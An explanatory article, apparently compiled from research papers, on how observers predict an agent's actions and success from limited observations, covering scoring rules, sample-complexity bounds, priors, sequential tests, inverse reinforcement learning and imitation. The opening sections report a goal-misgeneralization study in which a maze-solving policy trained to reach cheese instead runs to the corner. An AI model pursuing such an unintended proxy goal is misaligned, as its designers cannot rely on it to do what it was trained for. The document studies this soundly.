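# How humans and machines predict another agent from limited observation

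## What does it mean to predict another agent?

Predicting another agent means forecasting what it will do in a new situation from a limited record of what it has done before. Drivers do this with pedestrians, poker players do it with each other, and programs do it too. In "fictitious play", an early method that Brown published in 1951, each player in a game counts the other's past moves and treats the frequencies as probabilities. The problem has since come up in chess, robot football, tutoring software and self-driving cars. It is usually called "opponent modelling", even when the other agent is a partner. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action or its current goal.

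### A mouse in a maze

Suppose someone watches a few videos of an unfamiliar program steering a mouse through mazes. Each maze holds one piece of cheese, and each video ends with the mouse reaching it. The viewer must then predict which way the mouse will turn at a certain fork in a new maze, and whether it will get to the cheese.

Programs like this exist. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced them by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward. In training, the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and ran skilfully to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a sibling program whose cheese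 had appeared anywhere in a block of five squares by five at that corner. Its behaviour is mixed: it goes to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and in a few to neither. (The maze reappears, with the cheese in the top-left corner, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).)

In this example, the viewer is the *observer* and the program is the *target agent*. The target agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The rule may involve chance, so the agent may turn left at a fork on one run and right at the same fork on the next. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions from one run, which here is one video. A *reward function* describes numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. The first program got points for cheese in training, but "points for reaching the corner" describes its later behavior much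 better, so knowing how someone trained an agent is not enough to predict what it will pursue.

An observer's *prior* is what the observer expects of agents in general before seeing a particular one. Most people expect a mouse to want cheese, for example. Machines can also have priors. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a neural network called ToMnet learned to predict the behaviour of a population of simple simulated agents. Even when it was given no past behaviour from a new member of that population, it made sensible predictions, such as that the agent would consume the only object within reach.

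The researchers first watched videos of the mouse and formed hunches about its behavior, which Peli Grietzer then tested on 5,239 mazes containing a fork where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances (cheese to corner in a straight line, and fork to cheese both in a straight line and in steps) raised that only to 82.4%, even with thousands of runs to learn from. The results only partly supported the hunches. One hunch was that the mouse takes the cheese more often when it is close to the corner, but the distance from fork to corner, used alone, predicted slightly worse than the constant guess.

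### Predicting actions and predicting success

The viewer's two questions call for different kinds of prediction. *Action prediction* forecasts what the target agent will do, and *success prediction* forecasts whether it will get a given task right. Someone who knows nothing about chess openings can safely predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even if they can't predict any of its moves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents this ability to predict success without predicting actions as useful, because people often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced or foreseen, and they need to know in advance whether those outputs will be good.

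Skill at predicting an agent's actions does not guarantee skill at predicting its success. An observer who predicts single moves with 95% accuracy, with independent errors, will get a full sequence of twenty moves right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Predicting success also takes knowledge of the task. Someone may be sure that a program will answer "1912" to a history question and have no idea whether 1912 is correct. Predicting success also requires a standard for what counts as success. A mouse that navigates perfectly to an empty corner has still failed by its designers' standard.

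*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people could predict both the exact answers and the success of a program that answers questions about photographs. Given a photograph and a question, 88 untrained online workers predicted whether the program would answer correctly. They were right 59.88% of the time, slightly worse than the 61.52% they would have scored by always saying "correct". They were too optimistic, expecting a correct answer about three-quarters of the time. Another 173 untrained workers had to pick the program's exact answer from a list of 1,000, and were right 24.81% of the time, compared with 15.79% for always guessing its most common answer, "yes". In a smaller follow-up on seven questions, 50 practice examples with feedback raised accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21% to 51%, but raised accuracy at predicting success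 by only 13 percentage points.

Measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct prediction. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), language models predicted the type of action a partner would take in a shared simulated environment. Under a lenient rule, naming the action already under way counted as correct, so a model that saw its partner walking down a hallway could answer "navigate" and be right. When only the next action counted, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points, more than a third of its value.

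### Scoring a prediction

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that come true, and it means little without a comparison. With four possible moves, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so an observer who scores 60% has learned something. In the mazes with a fork, predicting "cheese" every time is right more than 70% of the time, so an observer who scores 70% has done worse than that simple rule.

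The choice of comparison can even reverse a conclusion. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recomputed their workers' score so that the program's successes and failures carried equal weight. A constant guess scores 50% by that measure, and the workers scored 54.24%. They therefore did have some sense of when the program would fail, which their optimism had hidden in the original score.

Forecasts are often probabilities, which are usually evaluated with the *Brier score*. This is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

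- A forecast of 0.7 costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the mouse reaches the cheese.
- The same forecast costs (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

No observer can always reach a score of zero, because some behavior is random. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is a 0.7 chance of heads on every toss, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Many AI systems also vary from run to run on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of a set of tasks, with deliberate randomness switched off where the settings allowed it. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently. They also tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but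 in a different order, which makes the exact sequence harder to forecast than the kinds of action.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency.

- An observer gives ten mazes an 80% chance each and the mouse finishes eight: the forecasts are calibrated.
- The mouse finishes five: the observer was overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. An observer who predicts 71.4% for every maze with a fork is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable Brier score of about 0.20, but cannot tell one maze from another. The ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures is called *discrimination*. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their own finished work. Recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones, but on GAIA, a collection of web-browsing and file-handling tasks, they were no better at telling their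 successes from their failures.

### Why "how many observations?" is an incomplete question

An *observation* is one unit of evidence about the target agent, and studies use different units. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed observers 20 consecutive steps of an agent moving about a grid, which is 20 observations if the unit is a single action and one if it is a trajectory. Each of the 50 practice examples in the photograph experiment was a separate question with a separate answer. These counts cannot be converted into one another. An observer learns almost nothing about an agent from watching it take 20 steps down a corridor with no side exits, and a whole maze can be just as uninformative. Only a little over half of the 10,000 mazes that Grietzer generated contained a fork between the cheese and the corner, and in the rest, the mouse's path could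 not show which of the two it was after.

The number of observations needed also depends on the accuracy wanted, and statistics offers formulas for this trade-off. Some levels of accuracy are out of reach for a given observer, however many observations are available. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's failures vary with how winding the road is, so a simple rule using that one variable predicts its trips well. Two others fail in patterns that no simple rule using windingness and fog would capture. The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error achievable by any predictor in a given class, where the class has a fixed budget of data, computing power or another resource. Someone with better instruments and more time may therefore be able to predict a car that looks erratic to a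 passenger.

An observer's prior assumptions can greatly change how many observations it needs. Albrecht and Stone point out that if a policy is deterministic and fixed, the agent will always do the same thing after the same history, so seeing it once is enough. If the policy is random, the observer must estimate frequencies, and if it changes over time, old evidence becomes less reliable. An observer who assumes that every mouse is either a pure cheese-seeker or a pure corner-seeker needs to see only one maze in which the two would behave differently. This assumption lets the observer predict sooner, but it may be wrong. An observer who applied it to the program that Mini and colleagues studied would reach a confident verdict after one maze and then make repeated mistakes.

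Finally, the answer depends on whether the new situations resemble the old ones. A difference between them is called *distribution shift*. In every training video, the mouse reaches the cheese, and the cheese is near the corner. A hundred more such videos would make an observer surer that the mouse will reach cheese near the corner, but they would provide very little evidence about whether it will reach cheese at the bottom left.

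### Human-like policies and other learned policies

A *learned policy* is one produced by machine learning rather than written by a programmer. A *human-like policy* is the policy of a person, or of a program built or trained to act as people do. The categories overlap because the first describes where a policy came from and the second describes what it resembles. A program trained on human behaviour is both learned and human-like, while a hand-written patrol routine is neither. The maze program is learned but not very human-like, because it keeps going to an empty corner.

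*Predictive representations (2024)* describes an example of this overlap. De Cothi and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents on the moves that individual people and rats had made in several mazes, then tested the agents in a new layout. One design, which learns which places tend to follow which, matched the paths of both people and rats more closely than two other designs did. All three had learned from the same behaviour, so even programs fitted to human data can differ in how closely they resemble people. People can also behave like simple programs. Jha and colleagues had ten people act out simple scripts, such as patrolling a grid, which made their behaviour highly mechanical for those few minutes.

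A policy can perform a task well without choosing as people do. *S1CogBench* (2026) compares how well models perform psychological tasks with how well they predict the choices people make in them. In one task, where the player uncovers nodes of a tree, a Qwen model earned 17.40 points, close to the 17.55 available from uncovering every node, but it predicted people's choices worse than a baseline that gave every option the same probability. In another task, Horizon, the open model that earned the most also predicted people best, so the relation between performance and similarity to people varies with the task.

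### Two ways to make the prediction

To predict what an agent will do in a new situation, an observer can infer the agent's goal and work out which actions would achieve it. Alternatively, the observer can find the most similar situations on record and predict that the agent will act as it did then. When a program infers the goal, the method is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it recovers a reward function from behaviour. Predicting from similar situations is a form of *imitation learning*. An observer who infers a goal may need far fewer observations, provided the agent does pursue one. Predicting from similar situations doesn't depend on the agent having a goal, but the observer must judge well which situations count as similar.

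People predict other agents both by inferring their goals and by copying from similar cases. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers 24 sample moves by a program on a grid of coloured squares, asked them to predict nine more, and then asked how they had done it. The 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and the 11 who described copying from similar squares got 27%. Random guessing would get 20%. The volunteers chose their own method, so those who inferred a goal may have been more attentive. Their method also suited the program, which did plan its moves to reach rewarding squares. In a second task, the program prescribed drugs based on six blood measurements. This time 78% of the volunteers copied from similar patients, and only one of the 72 tried to work out what the treatment was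 for. Lage and colleagues suspect that people rarely inferred a goal here because the task was unfamiliar.

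## How many observations are needed without assumptions about the agent?

An observer who knows nothing about an agent can still learn how often it succeeds. Suppose the mouse program runs in mazes drawn at random from a large collection, and the observer records only whether it reaches the cheese. Each observation is one maze, marked as a success or a failure. The share of successes on record will tend to be close to the true success rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives a number of trials that guarantees how close:

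n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error, δ is the acceptable chance of the estimate being off by more than that margin, and ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a margin of ten percentage points takes 185 trials, and a margin of five points takes 738. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% at a ten-point margin increases the number only from 185 to 265.

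These numbers are conservative because the formula holds for any true rate and any sample size. The usual normal approximation gives about 96 trials for the ten-point margin, but even that is more than many researchers can run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that tests of physical robots usually allow 10 to 60 trials per setting, since someone has to reset the scene by hand each time and large policies run slowly. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of 18 points for 60 trials and 43 points for 10.

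An observer needs fewer trials if the agent never fails during them. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. After 300 trials with no failures, an observer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445 trials for a margin of one percentage point because it also covers agents whose results vary much more.

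Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that not seeing a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug never causes it. Likewise, an agent that fails on average once in 150 tasks has about a 13% chance of completing 300 tasks without failing.

### Why a success rate is not enough

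Suppose two programs each get 80% of arithmetic tasks right. One makes errors at random. The other gets every long division wrong and everything else right, and a fifth of the tasks are long divisions. An observer who knows only the success rate should always predict "correct", and will be right 80% of the time with either program, however many trials they have seen. An observer who also recorded the kind of task could predict the second program perfectly.

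Keeping separate records for each kind of task requires many more trials, though. With 20 kinds, Hoeffding's formula gives 335 trials for each, or 6,700 in all, to have 95% confidence that all 20 estimates are within ten percentage points. The bound from the rule of three also becomes looser for each kind. If 300 trials without a failure are spread evenly over 20 kinds, each kind has only 15, which is still consistent with a failure rate of about 18% on any one kind.

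### Learning a whole policy

To predict every action, the observer has to learn the agent's policy. Suppose the policy is deterministic and the observer has a finite list of candidates, Π, that includes the true one. The observer watches the agent in randomly drawn situations, crosses off every candidate that disagrees with something the agent did, and predicts with any candidate that is left. An observation is now one action in one situation. *Theoretical Machine Learning* (Schapire and Xi, 2008) proves how many observations this takes.

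1. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of situations. It agrees with one random observation with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^n.
2. The list holds at most |Π| bad candidates. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |Π|(1 − ε)^n, which is at most |Π|e^(−εn).
3. This chance is no more than δ once n reaches (1/ε) ln(|Π|/δ).

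With ε and δ both at 0.05, a list of 1,000 candidates requires about 198 observations. Doubling the list adds only 14, because the number of observations grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A list of all 2^100 (about 10^30) yes-or-no policies over 100 situations requires about 1,450.

That last number is higher than the 100 observations needed by an observer who could choose the situations and look at each one once. Random draws repeat some situations, but if all are equally common, 300 draws leave only about five unseen on average. The bound is higher partly because it also covers cases where some situations are much rarer than others. Schapire and Xi call it very loose, and value it for showing how the amount of data needed grows with the number of candidates.

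A more serious problem with the list of 2^100 policies is that observations don't help the observer predict unseen situations. For every policy that fits the observations and answers "yes" in an unseen situation, another fits them equally well and answers "no". *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) makes this precise. With 100 equally common situations, at least half are still unseen after 50 observations. Averaged over all the policies on the list, half of the guesses about those situations will be wrong, so the observer's average error is at least 25% whatever method it uses. If there are infinitely many situations and any pattern of answers is possible, no number of observations is enough for every case. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems. Sutherland adds that they concern the worst case or an average over all imaginable worlds, and that in the actual world some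 sets of candidates work better than others.

So an observer who assumes nothing about the agent can learn a rate but not a policy. Even a simple assumption helps. Suppose 100 tasks run from easy to hard, and the agent solves every task up to some level and none beyond it. Only 101 policies fit that description, one for each possible cut-off, so the bound falls from about 1,450 observations to about 152.

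If the true policy might not be on the list, one mismatch no longer rules a candidate out, and the observer has to estimate how often each candidate is wrong. Lecture slides from ENS Lyon combine Hoeffding's inequality with the counting argument above to get a bound of 2 ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε² observations. For 1,000 candidates, this is about 8,480 observations instead of 198. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only ensures that the chosen candidate's error is within five percentage points of the best on the list, which may itself be poor.

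*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) discusses the same kind of bound for policies observed over whole trajectories, where n counts trajectories, not actions. In general, the bound is no better for trajectories of 1,000 steps than for trajectories of ten, even with just two candidate policies, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

### What a prior buys

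Unlike a list of candidates, a prior makes some candidates more probable than others. Consider an agent with five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) that picks each with a fixed probability, whatever the situation. The observer does not know these probabilities but does know what population the agent comes from. A standard way to describe such a population is a *symmetric Dirichlet distribution*, in which a single number, α, controls how evenly agents spread their choices across the actions. When α is 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time, and when α is 3, most agents mix all five. Both populations come from *Machine Theory of Mind*, whose network learned to approximate the calculation that follows.

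If the agent has taken a certain action k times out of n, the probability that it takes that action next is

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

The observer starts as if it had already seen each action α times. Before any real observation, every action has a probability of 0.2. After one observed action, the probability of a repeat is (α + 1)/(5α + 1).

| | One action observed | Five identical actions observed |
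|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| α = 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The second observer would have to see 300 identical actions in a row to become as confident as the first is after one.

This only helps if the prior is right. Suppose an observer who expects agents with α = 0.01 meets one from the other population. The observer gives a repeat a 96% chance, but repeats happen on average 25% of the time. Its expected Brier score for that forecast is 0.69, compared with 0.19 for an observer with the correct prior.

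### Telling two candidates apart

Sometimes the observer only has to decide between two descriptions of an agent. Suppose the agent turns left at a fork 90% of the time under the first description and 50% of the time under the second. A left turn is then 1.8 times as likely under the first description as under the second, and a right turn is one-fifth as likely. The observer can multiply these ratios as the turns come in or, equivalently, add their logarithms. If the first description is true, the sum grows on average by 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 per turn. This average is the *expected log-likelihood ratio per observation*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a sum of ln 20, or about 3, so an observer who starts at even odds needs about eight turns to reach them.

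| True agent turns left | Other candidate turns left | Average gain per turn | Turns to reach about 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.37 | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | 82 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.011 | 275 |

An observation doesn't help distinguish the two candidates when both would behave the same way, as in a maze without a fork. If half the mazes have no fork, the observer needs twice as many observations. If one candidate would never do what the agent has just done, that single observation is enough to rule it out, leaving only the other.

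In the 1940s Abraham Wald turned this running sum into a test that stops as soon as the sum crosses a threshold. As *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) recounts, Wald showed that for two similar candidates the expected number of observations is about ln(1/error rate) divided by the divergence. Wald and Wolfowitz then proved that no other test with the same rate of false alarms is faster on average. Actual tests do not match Wald's formula exactly. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) measured the gap on published data and found that, for Wald's test, most of it usually came from using the promised error rate in the formula instead of the actual one.

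*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's formula to AI agents whose results vary from run to run, to check whether an agent's pass rate has dropped. Suppose the rate is either 90% or 80%, and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The check then takes about 72 runs on average if the true rate is 90%, and about 60 if it is 80%. A test of fixed size between the same two rates would take about 133 runs. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating an unknown rate to within five points would take 738. Much of the difference between Wald's figures and Hoeffding's comes from choosing between two known rates instead of estimating an unknown one, and some comes from stopping early.

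Early stopping also saves trials when the observer doesn't know either rate beforehand. In one simulated comparison of two robot policies in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests needed 25–35% fewer runs than a fixed batch of 2,000. But the observer must use a test designed for early stopping. Snyder and colleagues point out that if a fixed-size test is inconclusive, adding more trials and testing again invalidates its guarantee, because each extra test is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference.

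### Error that no observer can remove

If an agent turns left with probability p and the observer forecasts q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Observations can shrink only the second term. The first term comes from the agent's own randomness and remains even when the observer knows p exactly. For an agent that turns left 70% of the time, it is 0.21, the same as for the biased coin, and nobody can predict the agent's individual turns with more than 70% accuracy. With five actions, the maximum accuracy can be much lower. An observer who knows that an agent goes up 40% of the time and takes each of the other four actions 15% of the time will still be wrong 60% of the time.

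Because of this floor, forecasts become nearly as good as possible long before the observer knows the rate precisely. An observer who forecasts the frequency seen so far has an average excess error of p(1 − p)/n. For the agent that turns left 70% of the time, this is about 0.01 after 20 observations of the same fork, only 5% above the floor. Another 80 observations would lower the total score by less than 0.01. But the floor depends on what the observer records. The program that fails at long division looks random to someone who records only whether each answer is right.

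### What the formulas assume

All of these results require assumptions about how the observer gathers evidence, even those that require none about the agent's goals or design.

The observations must be independent. For robots, Snyder and colleagues require each trial to start from a fresh random draw of the starting conditions. Suppose someone tests an AI model on 60 tasks and runs each one five times. If the model does the same thing on all five runs of each task, the 300 runs count as only 60 observations, and seeing no failures puts an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate on new tasks, instead of 1%.

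The agent must also stay the same. People get tired or learn from their mistakes, and companies update their models. If an agent changes halfway through, the observed rate is an average over its old and new policies, which may differ from the rate under its current policy.

Finally, the situations to be predicted must come from the same source as those observed, with the same mix of common and rare cases. Under distribution shift, such as when someone moves the mouse's cheese, the guarantees no longer hold, no matter how many observations there are.

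## How far does inferring an agent's goal reduce the observations needed?

An observer who assumes that an agent has a goal can rule out most policies before seeing it act. For example, an agent that can move in four directions or stay where it is on a grid of 100 squares has 5^100 possible deterministic policies. By the counting argument for a finite list of candidates, an observer needs about 3,280 random observations to predict 95% of the agent's moves with 95% confidence. If the observer knows that the agent always takes a shortest route to some particular square, and knows how it chooses between equally short routes, only 100 policies remain, one for each square. The observer then needs about 152 observations.

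This saving holds only if the observer knows the grid well enough to work out the route to each square and the agent is heading for one of those squares.

### From behaviour to goal and back

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) generally follows four steps:

1. List the candidate reward functions. Each might give points for reaching one particular place. More generally, a reward function can be a weighted sum of features, such as cheese eaten and steps walked, and the candidates are then all the possible sets of weights.
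2. Work out how an agent with each reward function would behave. This takes a map or some other model of the environment, because the observer has to plan on the agent's behalf.
3. Compare these behaviours with what the agent did, and shift belief towards the candidates that fit.
4. To predict the agent in a new place, plan there with the candidates that remain, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

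Step 2 also requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. The simplest is that it always takes a best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal. The *noisy-rational* model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here P(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The number β measures how consistently the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes a best action. (Some papers divide by β instead, so that a larger β means a more random agent. One is Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.)

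Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first factor on the right is the prior. No prior is obviously neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all reward functions within a fixed range as equally likely can still make some policies more probable than others. The second factor is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, if each action depends only on the goal and the current situation.

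### Three steps towards one of three goals

Suppose a mouse is in an open room with cheese straight ahead, a nest to the left and water to the right. The observer knows the room's layout and thinks the three goals are equally likely. A mouse that wants the cheese steps straight ahead with probability 0.7, and a mouse that wants the nest or the water does so with probability 0.2. These probabilities stay the same at every step, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

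The mouse steps straight ahead. The probability that it wants the cheese is now 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.64. Two more steps in the same direction raise it to 0.96.

| Steps seen, all straight ahead | Probability that the goal is the cheese | Probability that the next step is straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The mouse moves partly at random, which keeps the last column from exceeding 0.70, so after three steps, more observations could hardly improve the forecast of the next step. The observer can also predict where the mouse will end up and what route it would take in a different room with the cheese elsewhere. An observer who only copies from similar situations would have just three steps in one room to copy from.

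However, a mouse that wants the cheese takes three such steps in a row only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Suppose the cheese-seeking mouse steps left or right with probability 0.15 each, and a mouse that wants the nest or the water steps towards it with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about six steps on average. Under the noisy-rational model, a single slip changes the estimate only a little. If the mouse stepped left after its three steps ahead, the probability that it wants the cheese would fall from 0.96 to 0.89.

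The more consistently an agent pursues its goal, the fewer observations an observer needs to infer it. If β were twice as high in the same room, a single step straight ahead would raise the probability that the cheese is the goal to 0.86, which took two steps before.

### What the theorems count

The published bounds for inverse reinforcement learning are far higher than three steps, mainly because they count something else.

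Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a world with n situations and k actions, a number of samples of order n² log(nk) is enough to find a reward function for which the agent's policy is optimal. They assume the observer already knows this policy but doesn't know how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and they use the samples to estimate those probabilities.

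Their bound also grows with the inverse square of a margin, which measures how clearly a suitable reward function can favour the agent's actions over every alternative. If every non-zero reward function leaves some alternative exactly as good, the margin is zero and no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated probabilities could make either option look better.

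*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021), by the same researchers, shows that every method needs at least order n log n samples in the worst case. As before, the goal is to find one reward function that produces the known policy, and the samples come from trajectories that show where actions lead. The proof uses a large family of problems with two actions each. The agent always takes the same action, but the other action leads to different places in different problems, so a reward function that is right for one problem is wrong for the rest. An observer must therefore work out which problem it is facing. The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly n, and the true growth rate lies between them.

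Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the harder task of recovering *all* the reward functions that would make the agent's policy optimal, with every value accurate to within ε. For each sample, the observer picks any situation, action and time step and sees where the action leads. With S situations, A actions and trajectories of H steps, the observer needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² samples in the worst case, though another term dominates if the observer wants extremely high confidence. If the rules of the environment do not change over time, H² replaces H³. The main theorem again assumes that the agent's policy is known.

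Including constants, the bound for unchanging rules is about 5,250 queries on average for ten situations, five actions, twelve steps, and rewards between −1 and 1 accurate to within 0.1 with 97% confidence. One of the hard cases in the proof shows why so many are needed. In it, an agent always pulls the first of several levers. Every lever opens the door to a bright room or a dark room with equal probability, except one, which opens the bright room slightly more often. If the agent ignores that lever, it cannot prefer the bright room. But the observer can't conclude this without finding out which lever is different, and a small difference in probability takes many pulls to detect.

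These results are compatible with inferring a goal from three steps. The mouse's observer already knew the room, so it didn't need to learn where steps lead, which is what all the samples in the theorems are used for. It also had three candidate goals instead of infinitely many, and it wanted the most likely one instead of a precise description of every reward function that fits. The three goals lay in different directions, so the observer could distinguish them from the mouse's first steps. The theorems describe how the number of observations needed in the worst case grows with the size of the world, not how many a typical agent needs.

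### Compared with imitation learning

An imitation learner needs neither a goal nor a map. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, a program looks for a policy that gives high probability to the actions the agent took in the situations it was in. Foster and colleagues prove that if the agent is deterministic and its policy is on a finite list Π, the copy falls short of the agent's expected total reward by at most

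8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here n is the number of trajectories, R is the highest possible total reward, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, keeping the shortfall below 5% of R takes about 1,700 trajectories. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many trajectories, and can take four times as many if the agent's own choices are random.

An intermediate step in the proof gives a guarantee more relevant to prediction. The squared distance between the agent's and the copy's probability distributions over whole trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whether or not the agent is random.

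Neither formula includes the length of the trajectories. Foster and colleagues find that long tasks need not be much harder to copy than short ones if the agent uses the same rule at every step and the total reward has a fixed ceiling. Earlier analyses had suggested that they are, because one wrong step can take the copy into situations that the agent never visited. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copies did no worse on longer tasks, and in the game they did slightly better.

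As in the counting argument, the number of trajectories needed grows with ln|Π|. On the grid of 100 squares, ln|Π| is about 161 for all deterministic policies and 4.6 for the 100 policies that each head for one square. The formula is the same whether a goal or some other assumption narrowed the list.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents whose reward is a weighted sum of d features. They use a variant of the noisy-rational model and assume that the observer knows the environment. Under these assumptions, the gap between the agent's distribution over trajectories and the predicted one shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. In environments where each action has only one possible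 outcome, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate than d/n.

This gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determined how quickly an observer could tell two candidates apart. When n is large and the model is correct, it averages about d/(2n) in such environments. With d = 10 features and n = 100 trajectories, the average is about 0.05, so an observer would need about 60 more trajectories to distinguish the real agent from the prediction at odds of 20 to 1.

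Cloning achieves the same d/n rate when a formula with d adjustable numbers describes the policy directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend inferring a reward when a few features explain the agent's goals but its policy is hard to write down. For example, a person navigating a large city may simply want to get home quickly, but a list of the turns this implies from every street corner would be very long. They recommend cloning when the policy has a short description, such as a robot's rule of turning left at every wall, and no available reward function would produce it.

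### Learning a reward by practising

Many programs that infer rewards have to learn about the environment by acting in it. In *adversarial imitation learning*, one part of the program looks for a reward function on which the agent does better than the program's current imitation of it. Another part then improves the imitation on that reward function by practising in the environment. These two steps repeat without the program being given the true reward.

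Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that the number of demonstrations this takes depends on the variety of possible reward functions, whereas for cloning it depends on the variety of possible policies. If only one reward function is possible, the program needs no demonstrations, because it can learn the behaviour through practice.

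Cloning can still need fewer demonstrations than an adversarial method if the agent is deterministic and the environment is random. Suppose an agent always pulls the same lever on a machine with unpredictable results. A cloning program only has to identify the lever. An adversarial program compares how often the agent and the copy end up in each situation, so it needs enough demonstrations to average out the machine's randomness. Halving the error takes twice as many demonstrations with cloning and four times as many with the adversarial method, so cloning needs fewer if the observer wants high enough accuracy.

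Li and colleagues also compared the methods on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. The table gives the average total reward over three training runs.

| Robot | Demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 5,816 |

The advantage is greatest for the humanoid, the most complicated of the three bodies. But only the adversarial program could practise controlling the robot, so the comparison does not isolate the value of inferring a reward. It also measures performance, not how well each copy's individual movements match the demonstrator's.

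### When assuming a goal saves nothing

Goal inference is most promising when the agent moves to a new environment, where its past actions may be a poor guide to what it will do. But many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and they may imply different actions in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli propose that an observer who knows nothing about which of these reward functions is the true one should predict the agent's behaviour by averaging them and planning with the result, which they call the *reward centroid*.

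For an agent that always acts optimally, the average reward function assigns 1 to the action the observer saw the agent take in a given situation and 0 to every other action. In situations where the observer has never seen the agent, all actions have the same value. Planning with this reward function amounts to repeating the agent's recorded actions wherever possible.

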